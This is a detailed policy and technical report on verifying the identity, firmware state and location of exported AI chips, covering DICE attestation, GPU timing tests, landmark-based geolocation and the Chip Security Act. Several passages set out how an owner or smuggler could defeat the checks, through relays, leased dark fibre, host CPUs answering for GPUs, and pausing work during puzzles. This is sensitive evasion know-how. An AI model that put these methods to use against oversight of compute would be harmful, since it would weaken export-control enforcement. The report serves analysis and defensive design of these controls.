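A record of measurements is useful only if the firmware that produced it recorded them accurately. If an attacker finds a flaw that lets altered firmware run, and that firmware can use the signing key, it can sign measurements that describe the original firmware. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard, addresses this by making the signing key depend on the firmware. DICE needs much less hardware than the group's better-known Trusted Platform Module, a security processor found in many PCs.

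A DICE chip starts with a unique secret in its fuses. Before the first piece of firmware runs, permanent code measures it and combines the measurement with the secret to produce a new secret. The code passes the new secret to the firmware and blocks access to the original until the next reset. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next, erasing its own secret before it hands over control.

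Small numbers show the effect. In this toy version, the chip multiplies the secret by the measurement, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder:

| Case | Fused secret | Measurement of firmware 1 | Secret passed to firmware 1 | Measurement of firmware 2 | Secret passed to firmware 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 123 | 45 | 490 | 88 | 742 |
| Firmware 2 altered | 123 | 45 | 490 | 89 | 223 |
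| Firmware 1 altered | 123 | 46 | 613 | 88 | 467 |
| A different chip | 200 | 45 | 928 | 88 | 944 |

The chip generates its signing key from the number in the last column, so each row produces a different key. An attacker who alters firmware 2 receives 223. Signing with the original key would require 742, and calculating 742 would require 490, which firmware 1 has already erased. In the toy version the attacker could work backwards from 223 to 490, because multiplication is reversible. Real chips use hash-based functions, which nobody can reverse in practice, and numbers of 256 bits or more.

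A legitimate update changes the key too, so each stage signs a certificate that covers the next stage's key and measurement. A verifier can follow the certificates to confirm that the new key belongs to the same chip and see which firmware it goes with. If attackers stole the key of a flawed version, updating the firmware would give the chip a key they don't have.

This protection is weaker when the flaw lies early in the chain. Anyone who learns 490 can calculate the final secret for any version of firmware 2, and anyone who physically extracts the fused secret can calculate every secret derived from it.

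Nvidia uses DICE by name in its networking products. In the BlueField-3, a processor that manages a server's network traffic, one certificate comes from the factory and the chip generates later ones each time it starts, as Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. The H100 applies the same principle, except that its identity key is in the fuses and never changes. The GPU derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with firmware measurements, and the identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. A verifier can therefore recognise the same GPU after a firmware update and still tell that the firmware has changed.

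### One attestation, step by step

Nertney describes the exchange from the side of Nvidia's checking service, and Gu and colleagues from the side of the GPU. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The customer's software picks a random nonce of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU through the driver.
2. The GPU puts the nonce in a report with 64 measurement records, which hold hashes of firmware and settings. It signs the report with the attestation key.
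3. The verifier collects the five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a tampered driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.
4. The verifier checks each certificate's signature against the certificate above it and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
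5. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one the customer sent.
6. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. It then downloads Nvidia's reference files for those versions, which list the correct hashes, and checks the signatures and certificates on the files.
7. It compares the hashes in the report with those in the reference files. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
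8. The customer looks at the result and decides whether to use the GPU.

The reference files are easy to obtain. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, an Internet Engineering Task Force wiki page, shows how an ordinary web request returns the list of them, arranged by product and firmware version. Each file describes a version of a product, not an individual chip, so only the certificates distinguish one H100 from another.

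A customer can run the checks on its own computers or leave them to Nvidia's service, which returns a signed result. To catch replays, the service stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second request that uses it for the same GPU. Checking locally suits sites without an internet connection, but Nertney warns that their information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

Anyone who checks a revoked certificate will learn not to trust it, but revocation does not switch the GPU off. Nvidia could in principle revoke the certificate of a GPU it knew to be stolen, but the thief could still use the GPU for any work that doesn't require attestation.

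Even a customer who checks everything locally depends heavily on Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key, signs its firmware and publishes the correct hashes. A matching hash proves that the firmware is the version Nvidia published, but not that this version is free of flaws or hidden functions. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues more generally that a software hash means little until somebody ties it to an audit or to published code.

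A mismatch can also occur without an attack. Hopper GPUs can permanently turn off faulty memory channels by setting fuses, which lets a damaged GPU keep working but changes its measurements. Nvidia explained in an advisory that drivers older than a certain version don't recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in a large AI cluster, one bad signal could cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

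### What the report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result that a verifier receives. Set against the questions that an export-control official might ask, it looks like this:

| Question | In the result? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU, and which one? | Yes: certificate status, model and a unique identifier |
| Which firmware is it running? | Yes: driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the hashes match |
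| Is secure boot on? | Yes |
| Are the debugging functions on? | Yes |
| Which switches connect it to other GPUs? | Optional, in the newest version of the format |
| Is it in confidential-computing mode? | No separate field, though the hashes of its settings may reflect this |
| What program is it running? | No |
| Who owns it or is using it? | No |
| Where is it? | No |

The debugging field matters because engineers use debugging functions to look inside a running chip, and an attacker could do the same. In full confidential mode, the H100 turns off the standard debugging connection.

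The "driver version" does not cover the part of the driver that runs on the server. A developer who had altered that part asked on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, why attestation still succeeded. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, along with the VBIOS and the fuses. A customer who wants to check the driver itself has to use a similar report from the server's main processor.

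That second report can also cover the software a customer starts with. Nvidia describes combining the two reports so that the verifier sees the state of both the GPU and the protected virtual machine, the isolated software environment that uses the GPU. Even then, the hashes identify only what was loaded at the start, not what the customer does with it afterwards. This is consistent with the purpose of confidential computing, which is to hide the customer's work from the operator.

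The check also typically happens only once, at start-up. One check before sending data may be enough for a hospital, but a chip can be shipped abroad after it passes, so an export-control check would have to repeat the challenge. Even repeated checks wouldn't show that the chip had moved, because a GPU restarted in Shenzhen with the same firmware and settings would get the same result as it did in Singapore.

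### Signed reports and ordinary telemetry

Data-centre operators also collect telemetry from their GPUs, such as temperature, power use, memory use and how busy each one is. Most of it reaches the operator through the driver, which reads a counter on the GPU and passes the value to a monitoring program that sends it over the network. The GPU does not sign the value, and whoever controls the server can change it in the driver, in the monitoring program or on the network.

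The monitoring program could sign the value, but that would prove only which program sent it. The value would be trustworthy only if firmware inside the GPU read the counter and included it in a report signed with the GPU's own key. No field in Nvidia's list is reported this way. The device identifiers that led Lava to 32 B300s in China were also telemetry, and they were useful because nobody had bothered to falsify them.

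An owner can't alter the signed report unnoticed, but can still stop it from leaving the server. Nvidia doesn't try to prevent this kind of denial of service. A missing report is therefore not proof of tampering, and the verifier needs a rule for handling missing reports.

Outside confidential mode, a server's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested how far confidential mode restricts this by reading about 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with about 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. The researchers could not establish what all of those 1,042 positions contain and asked Nvidia why they remain visible.

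In full confidential mode, the setting that best protects the GPU from its operator, Nvidia also disables the performance counters, because someone watching them could infer what a customer's program is doing. This removes some of the most useful data for monitoring how people use the GPU, which a regulator might want as evidence of large training runs.

### Inferring use from timing

Server software with administrator rights can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's telemetry counters. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for signs of use that don't depend on the counters or on any trusted hardware. They proposed giving the GPU a puzzle and timing the answer. If the GPU is also running an AI model, the two jobs compete and the answer arrives later.

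They built three kinds of puzzle. The first requires many parallel guesses at the input of a hash function, and it uses a lot of memory. Another consists of long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last. The third uses large matrix multiplications, the operation that dominates the work of AI models, and so occupies the circuits that such models use most. The tests ran on an Nvidia T4, a smaller and older data-centre GPU, and on an H100. The times below are averages, with openly available language models running alongside the puzzles:

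| Puzzle | GPU | No model | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash guessing | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | not reported |
| Sequential steps | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | 6.0 s (Llama-2, 12 GB) |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s (Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB) |

Every model slowed every puzzle it ran alongside, but larger models did not always cause longer delays. Llama-2 took up six times as much memory as TinyLlama but slowed the sequential puzzle less. Monfared and colleagues attribute such differences to the circuits each model uses.

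A verifier can learn very little from a single answer to the hash puzzle, because the solving time depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so an idle GPU that averages 19 seconds would take longer than 33 seconds about one time in six. The verifier has to average many answers to tell an idle GPU from one running TinyLlama. Solving times for the sequential puzzle vary far less. Over 100 runs on an idle T4, they averaged 5.216 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds.

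Their fourth measurement tests memory instead of calculation. The verifier fills 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data and then sends nonces at unpredictable moments up to two minutes apart. The GPU must hash each nonce with parts of the stored data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 tests, this delayed the response by more than 350 milliseconds, which made the two cases easy to distinguish.

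The GPU in that experiment had 96 GB of memory, so a model could use the remaining 36 GB without disturbing the data. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B fit in that space, but Qwen2.5-72B did not and clearly affected the response times. The test therefore detects only models that need more than the spare memory, and it leaves an honest user with little more than a third of the GPU's memory.

The puzzles run continuously, so they use extra power and slow down the customer's own work. The memory test barely affects power or speed, because the GPU is free between challenges.

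Monfared and colleagues call their results indicators, not proof. They set no threshold for deciding that a GPU is in use and did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss real activity. They do not claim that the tests fully resist an owner who tries to cheat, for instance by pausing other work whenever a puzzle arrives. The memory test is harder to evade this way because the data must be in place beforehand.

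The tests also cannot identify an individual chip. Monfared and colleagues suggest using small rounding differences between GPU models to check that an answer came from the right model, but they accept that another GPU of the same model could do the work. A smuggler could keep one H100 in Singapore to solve the puzzles for another in Shenzhen. Timing tests would therefore need to be combined with a signature from the device identity key, and even then a slow answer would show only that the GPU was busy, not whether its job was permitted.

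## 2024 and 2025: combining chip identity with timed replies

Nvidia's signed reports identify a GPU but not its location. A timed reply limits how far away the responding device can be, but an unsigned reply could come from any device. In an April 2024 report for IAPS, Brass and Aarne proposed combining the two, so that the chip would sign each challenge with its own key and landmarks would time the signed replies.

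They expected that the security processors already in Nvidia and AMD chips could do this after a firmware update. The chip would need a unique key, a limited interface for answering challenges, and software for contacting the landmarks. It would not need a reliable clock, because the landmark can time the whole round trip. An owner might be able to change the time on the chip, so not relying on it removes one way to cheat.

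### Finding a chip or ruling out a country

Brass and Aarne distinguished two problems. The "general geolocation problem" is to find a chip that could be anywhere in the world. A regulator would have to solve it to trace stolen chips or discover a large unreported cluster. Finding clusters would also require locating chips to within a few kilometres, which delay measurements rarely achieve.

The "anti-smuggling geolocation problem" requires showing only that a chip is not in a restricted country such as China or Russia. A landmark in a permitted country times the chip's reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. If a circle of that radius around the landmark doesn't reach any restricted country, the chip passes, wherever in the circle it is. An owner who slows the replies only enlarges the circle, which makes the chip more likely to fail.

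This check also needs fewer landmarks. Brass and Aarne thought several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. They recommended adding this narrower check to chips as soon as possible and left the general problem for further research.

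The narrower check can miss licence breaches. A chip licensed for Singapore but moved to Malaysia would still pass, because it is outside China. Catching that move would require a landmark close enough to confirm that the chip is in Singapore.

### Tokyo and Shanghai

For a worked example, Brass and Aarne took average one-way travel times between data centres from WonderNetwork's public measurements. A Japanese company has bought a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. They multiplied each time by 200 km per millisecond, the speed of light in fibre:

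| Where the chip really is | One-way time to Osaka | Greatest possible distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | Not in China |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | Could be in China |

The second result doesn't prove that the chip is in China. The slow connection makes the bound more than three times the true distance from Osaka to Shanghai, which is about 1,365 km. But a chip in Japan should have answered much faster, and Brass and Aarne consider that enough to justify an investigation.

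The Tokyo chip passes by a small margin. The nearest part of China, at its border with Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km from Osaka. Another 0.15 ms of one-way delay would have extended the circle into China. The circle already includes part of North Korea, but Brass and Aarne discount that area because they doubt that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 ms.

Both bounds assume that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, which brings several large Chinese cities inside the circle:

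| City | Approximate distance from Osaka | Within 933 km? | Within 1,400 km? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang | 1,315 km | No | Yes |
| Dalian | 1,320 km | No | Yes |
| Changchun | 1,345 km | No | Yes |
| Shanghai | 1,365 km | No | Yes |
| Qingdao | 1,380 km | No | Yes |
| Ningbo | 1,415 km | No | No |
| Beijing | 1,780 km | No | No |

An honest chip in Tokyo would therefore fail the more secure version of the check. Brass and Aarne expected this kind of failure in perhaps more than half of cases, but they gave no details of their trials, so the figure is only a rough guide. The rate would also depend heavily on how close the landmarks were.

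The vacuum limit causes those failures, but it also protects against links that are faster than fibre. A perfectly straight radio link could carry a reply from Shanghai to Osaka in about 4.55 ms, just under the time for the Tokyo chip, but building one across the sea would be very difficult. A satellite 550 km up would be too slow, because the detour through space lengthens the path to about 1,800 km and the travel time to 6 ms. Assuming fibre speed therefore carries little practical risk for this pair of cities.

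A closer landmark would largely avoid the choice. Brass and Aarne left out a Tokyo landmark only for the exercise. The nearest part of China is about 1,080 km from Tokyo, so a chip that answered a Tokyo landmark in less than 3.6 ms one way could not be in China, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A good connection within one city should be much faster than that.

### The seven-step design

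IAPS later published a more detailed design, drawing on interviews with seven academics. They included Kohls and Weinberg, who worked on two of the accuracy studies described earlier. The design has seven steps:

1. **Set up the landmarks.** The operator rents servers from cloud companies, mainly in countries that legally import many AI chips and near the borders of restricted countries. The servers should connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delay.
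2. **Calibrate them.** The landmarks time replies from each other, as in constraint-based geolocation, and repeat this as the network changes.
3. **Prepare the owner's network.** Firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner has to let the landmarks' messages through. IAPS wants owners to receive clear notice of this requirement.
4. **Authenticate the chip.** The chip contacts a landmark over an encrypted connection and proves its identity with a certificate from the factory.
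5. **Measure the delay.** The first landmark passes the chip's network address to others near its claimed location. Each one typically sends 20 challenges and keeps the shortest round-trip time.
6. **Estimate the location.** The landmarks convert these times into distances, sign the results and share them. Together they define an area where the chip could be.
7. **Repeat and investigate.** The operator compares results over hours or days and flags a chip only if they are consistently suspicious.

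Keeping the shortest time helps honest owners on busy networks. If 19 replies take between 12 and 40 ms and one takes 9 ms, the chip must be close enough to have answered in 9 ms. An average would make the chip look farther away.

IAPS notes that halving the round-trip time assumes equal speeds in both directions, and that more sophisticated methods can correct for a difference. An upper limit on distance doesn't need this correction. Each direction takes at least the distance divided by the maximum signal speed, so half the total can't be less than that.

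Calibration has a larger effect on security, because calibrated circles are reliable only if the chip's connection is no faster than the landmarks' connections. Repeating the test removes the effect of temporary congestion but does not help if the owner has a permanently faster route.

The design also depends on chips staying in contact. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, so the system cannot detect diversion during shipping. It can only reveal later that a chip never reported from its destination. To account for chips that are legitimately offline, IAPS would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning.

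### Tying the timed reply to the GPU

A GPU normally has no internet connection of its own. A challenge arrives at the server's network port, and the server's main processor, the host CPU, passes it to the GPU and sends back the answer. The owner controls the software on that CPU, so the hardest part of the design is making sure that the landmark times the GPU rather than the host computer.

Suppose that the licence requires a GPU to stay in Singapore, but the owner moves it to Shenzhen and leaves the original server behind. A nearby landmark could run the check in three ways:

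| What the landmark checks | What the owner can do | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| The host CPU signs each reply | Answer from Singapore without involving the GPU | About 1 ms |
| The GPU signs once, then the CPU answers timed challenges | Get one signature from Shenzhen, then answer from Singapore | About 1 ms |
| The GPU signs every timed challenge | Forward every challenge to Shenzhen | 26 ms through fibre |

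Only the last version measures the distance to the GPU. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and the owner can't avoid the signal's round trip between them because each signature has to cover a fresh nonce.

O'Gara and colleagues describe this version, in which the server checks that a key unique to the chip signed the response and also measures how long the response took. The IAPS design likewise requires the CPU to pass on the GPU's signed messages without being able to create them. But it checks the chip's identity in its fourth step and measures delay in its fifth, and it does not specify that the GPU signs each of the 20 timed replies. An implementation that missed the requirement on the CPU could follow the steps and still be vulnerable to the second trick.

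### How steady does the signature have to be?

When the GPU signs every reply, the round trip includes the signing time, so uncertainty about that time becomes uncertainty about distance. Neither Brass and Aarne nor the seven-step design includes measurements of how long a GPU takes to produce a signed report or how much that time varies. Without those measurements, the method's precision on a real H100 is unknown.

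Any variation is easy to convert, because every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound at fibre speed. Other GPU tasks show how large it could be:

| Time that the landmark cannot account for | Added to the distance bound |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km |
| 18 ms, the standard deviation of a five-second puzzle on an idle T4 | 1,800 km |
| 29 ms, or 1% of a 2.9-second task on an H200 | 2,900 km |

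The T4 figure comes from the sequential puzzle that Monfared and colleagues tested. The H200 task comes from *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which used it to tell individual GPUs apart by small hardware differences. The paper gives only the task's approximate length, so the 1% is an illustration. Both tasks take far longer than a signature should, and a small security processor with nothing else to do would probably have much steadier timing.

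In the Tokyo example, the Osaka circle stops less than 30 km short of China, so less than 0.3 ms of unexplained round-trip delay would extend it to China. Taking the fastest of 20 replies would remove most random variation, but not a constant delay that the landmark had failed to subtract.

Subtracting too much creates the opposite risk, that the landmark will underestimate the distance. Tee and Happel warn that this might happen if an owner overclocks the chip (runs it faster than intended) or finds a quicker way to perform the task.

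For a location check, the chip could send Nvidia's full attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records, once and then sign only the nonce in each timed round. A hash made with a secret inside the GPU, as in the scheme Kohls and Diaz suggested for servers, might be faster still. Either method would need firmware that supports the shorter exchange.

### Timing the server by mistake

Research on rented GPUs shows how easily a measurement can reach only the host server and not the GPU inside it. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) wanted to let customers check a rented machine without the vendor's signing keys. They used measurement devices around the world to time a connection to a server containing an Nvidia B200. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one because its time was impossibly short for its registered location.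 Times from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried.

The nearest device received its reply in 0.79 ms, which alone put the server within 79 km. For a server with an older V100 GPU, the tightest single bound was 298 km, and the estimated position was further off, at 270 km from the declared site. The researchers attribute the difference to how close the nearest landmark was. In another test, a server that claimed to be in Sofia measured its own delays to 30 distant landmarks. The tightest bound was 3,168 km, which could not rule out Reykjavik.

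All these times measured the server's network connection, and the GPU took no part in the replies. Alpay and Alpay separately measured small timing differences within the GPU, which act as a fingerprint, and put a hash of both results in one certificate. They argue that this defeats a relay, because another GPU could not reproduce the fingerprint.

However, the hash only shows that nobody changed the two results after they were combined. The server near the landmark could answer the timed connection while a GPU elsewhere supplied the fingerprint. The 44 km figure is good evidence that nearby landmarks can locate a server precisely, but not that they can locate the GPU as precisely.

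One way to close this gap is to keep the device that answers challenges physically attached to the GPU. IAPS notes that some newer products place a CPU and GPU close together, which limits how far apart an owner could move them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger arrangement, in which a tamper-proof enclosure would hold both the AI chip and a separate secure processor that answers the challenges. Tampering could destroy the AI chip. Development would take an estimated one to two years, and mass production and fitting the enclosures to existing chips would take another year.

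### Relays and private fibre

Once the GPU signs every timed reply, an ordinary relay gives a smuggler little advantage. A virtual private network or proxy in the permitted country has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the answer, which usually adds delay. To make a distant chip look close, the smuggler needs a faster route.

Dark fibre, which is cable that a company has installed but isn't using, could provide one. A customer can lease it for private traffic. Brass and Aarne put the price of one strand at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. They calculated that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 per month, which corresponds to a length of 78 miles, or about 125 km.

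A smuggling operation on the scale of the $300 million case from October 2026 could afford that. One line could also serve every chip in a data centre, and a company that already leases fibre could send these small messages over it at almost no extra cost.

Paying for a private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier uses a calibrated distance bound, but not if the bound already assumes a straight fibre. In the earlier example with three landmarks, calibration allowed 75 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. A chip at the end of a straight private line 1,000 km long could reply in 10 ms, so the calibrated bound would wrongly place it within 750 km of the landmark.

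Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much time an attacker could save in practice. They also point out that the landmarks around a chip are rarely spread evenly. If most are on one side, faster replies could pull the estimated position towards that side and make the wrong position look more certain.

Private fibre is therefore most useful near a border or when the calibration allows generous delays. It cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore if replies must reach the landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds, because the round trip takes 26 ms even through a straight fibre.

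### Nearby landmarks, registries and route checks

Placing landmarks near the chip's declared site makes private fibre less useful for faking a location. If a landmark in Gdansk accepts any reply within 2 ms, a chip in Kaliningrad could pass the check over a private line, because the round trip takes about 1.25 ms. A 1 ms limit would prevent this, but an honest owner in Gdansk would also have to meet it, which requires a good connection and a very predictable signing time.

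Brass and Aarne say that precise checks might require several landmarks in different parts of each city, which would raise the cost. For sites near borders, IAPS suggests supplementing delay measurements with authenticated signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

A chip registry would record each chip's unique identifier, the buyer's name (which Nvidia's certificates lack), and the place where the buyer has agreed to keep the chip. The verifier could then compare the measurements with that location.

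The registry also limits which false claims are useful. If a chip in South Africa has a Canadian registration, its owner could try to hide the mismatch by slowing every reply. The delays would have to be so long that the chip could be almost anywhere, which would be suspicious. A smuggler would do better to obtain chips registered within a few hundred kilometres of where they will really be, but this is much harder for someone who needs thousands of them.

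But a registry is accurate only if it is kept up to date. Avellar and Grunewald, discussing a registry for a different kind of inspection, warn that covering exports from third countries would require cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which may not be available everywhere. A shell company could register a chip truthfully and then not report the next sale, so the timed check would have to detect the move.

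The verifier can also use a tool called traceroute to list the network equipment along the path to a chip, then compare that list with the measured delay and with databases of internet addresses. If a chip supposedly in Malaysia answers through equipment in Hong Kong, the operator can ask the owner and the internet provider why. Brass and Aarne also suggest looking for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay, although an ordinary change of internet provider could cause those too.

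A private line may be invisible to traceroute. The last public machine on the route could be in Malaysia, with everything beyond it under the owner's control. Internet providers and the exchanges where networks connect might have helpful records, but a foreign provider may not share them. IAPS says in its design that these checks increase the risk of discovery. Brass and Aarne were more cautious and listed reliable detection of dark fibre as an open research question.

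Avellar and Grunewald compare timed-reply checks to an email spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through, and do not claim that the checks can stop every capable adversary. A shell company has to keep its story consistent in every check, because one convincing mistake can expose it to the authorities. Avellar and Grunewald recommend running timed-reply checks continuously as a first step, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

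### The H100 prototype

Advocates often point to a working demonstration on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported that the demonstration used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs on Google's servers. That suggests a verifier could use existing cloud infrastructure instead of installing its own machines. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", while CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* refers to "working prototypes" in the plural.

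None of these accounts names the builder or gives the number of GPUs, their distances from the landmarks, or the size of the errors. None describes a test against a relay, a private fibre line or an owner who had altered the host's software. They also don't specify whether the GPU signed every timed reply, which would determine whether the prototype solved the main engineering problem. The demonstration is evidence that existing hardware can take part in such a check, but not that the check is accurate or secure.

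The remaining work might not take long. Transformer quotes an IAPS estimate that implementation could take as little as six months. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think it would be much work for Nvidia. Both judgements are about making the feature work, and testing it on many networks and against owners determined to defeat it could take longer.

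### Landmark numbers and costs

In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that their scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assumed that it would need several dozen landmarks at most, and that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that. They called these server figures "extremely tentative".

Their arithmetic is plausible for a small network. Servers for 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, and up to nearly $1.3 million over five. They did not give a separate cost for writing the firmware.

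Later estimates are much higher and divide the costs differently:

| Source | Landmarks | Annual cost per landmark | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass and Aarne | Several dozen at most | $2,000–6,500, plus set-up | Under $1 million for the whole scheme over several years |
| IAPS estimate in Transformer | 100–500 | About $25,000 | Equivalent to $2.5–12.5 million a year, with firmware possibly under $1 million more |
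| Avellar and Grunewald | Not given | Not given | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks |

Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 report for both of their figures, but it contains neither. Its $1 million figure covers the entire scheme, while they apply that amount to firmware alone. Their range for landmarks matches the numbers that Transformer attributed to IAPS, since 100 servers at $25,000 each cost $2.5 million and 500 cost $12.5 million. The larger range may therefore come from a later IAPS estimate.

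Part of the difference may reflect different aims. Brass and Aarne needed only enough landmarks to rule out restricted countries. AI Frontiers gives a figure of fewer than 500 for good accuracy worldwide, and notes that a network concentrated around countries with a high risk of smuggling could be smaller and cheaper. But the later cost per server is also about four to twelve times as high, so the number of servers doesn't explain the whole difference.

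Even $12.5 million a year would be small compared with the value of the chips in a single large smuggling case. But the estimates cover only firmware and landmarks, not the time honest owners would spend configuring their networks and explaining failed checks, or the cost of employing people to investigate flagged chips.

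## 2025 and 2026: the Chip Security Act and the dispute over backdoors

The IAPS design works only if chip vendors write the firmware and owners run the checks. In May 2025, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require this for exported chips. The bill set off a public argument over whether American chips would contain backdoors. The case for telling owners exactly how a location check works comes largely from that argument.

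### How the bill began

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, planned a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules on location verification. According to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*, Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. This requirement would have been close to a kill switch, which can disable a chip after its sale.

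Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 9 May. Eight members introduced it in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House bill, and Foster co-sponsored it.

Huizenga's House bill, the *Chip Security Act*, directed Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. Although the bill did not include a start-up lock, people who feared a kill switch could point to this wording.

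### Four versions of the text

The sponsors rewrote the bill several times. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text, appeared in July 2025. The next month Huizenga drafted another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), to attach to that year's defence bill. That amendment did not become law, and he tried again in June 2026 with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

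| Version | What an exported chip would need | Deadline for Commerce | Reports to BIS | Clause on kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | No |
| July 2025 | The same, but audits, company certifications and timed pings all count | One year | The same | Yes |
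| August 2025 | A mechanism that "permits location verification", with the same options | One year | The same | Yes |
| June 2026 | A mechanism that can verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Assessment begins at once; report to Congress within 210 days, proposed rule within 270 days, final rule within one year | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to such a place | Yes |

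All four apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. From July 2025, the sponsors excluded companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, and products not marketed for AI data centres. The June 2026 amendment also exempts chips inside the United States and says that the Act does not require physical changes to hardware.

The options added in July 2025 matter more than the change of deadline. Under the first, an inspector can count the chips at the approved site. Under the second, a company headquartered in the United States can certify that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them. That would suit an American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia. The June 2026 amendment calls these certifications "attestations", although they are made by the company and not signed by a chip. The third option is "ping-based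 location verification through a trusted landmark server", the timed reply described in the previous section. Commerce may also accept other methods.

Commerce could therefore carry out the June 2026 version with audits and company statements, without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark. The opening assessment makes this more likely, because Commerce must first recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms, and the later requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with those recommendations. Commerce may also waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they would unduly burden American companies while foreign competitors sell similar chips without them.

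The June 2026 amendment also narrowed the goal. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder who learned that a chip approved for Singapore was in Malaysia had to report it. Under the amendment, the check only has to establish whether the chip has reached a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. This is close to the anti-smuggling check that Brass and Aarne recommended. The move to Malaysia would no longer be covered unless Commerce added Malaysia to the list.

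The reporting rule that the June 2026 amendment would allow suits location checks based on timed replies better than the earlier rule does. Under the earlier rule, a company must report only "credible information" of diversion, so it can avoid finding any by not looking. Under the newer rule, it would have to report every failure to confirm a chip's location, so late or missing replies would count against the chip's owner. The amendment first allows a reasonable time for repairs, which honest owners with faulty equipment would need. However, Commerce could leave this reporting rule out.

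### What the kill-switch clause does

Since July 2025, each version has included a clause under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip work only inside a permitted area.

The Act's clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require them, but it doesn't forbid a vendor to build one. CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June 2026 amendment adds that the Act does not limit Commerce's other enforcement powers. Whether those powers would extend to a kill switch is a separate legal question.

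The word "backdoor" does not appear in any of the four texts. The closest protection concerns mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip. In June 2026, the wording changed to "meaningfully undermine", which could allow a mechanism that introduces a small risk.

By August 2025, the sponsors had removed the passage that caused the most concern, which would have required studies of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work and ways to check what a chip is computing.

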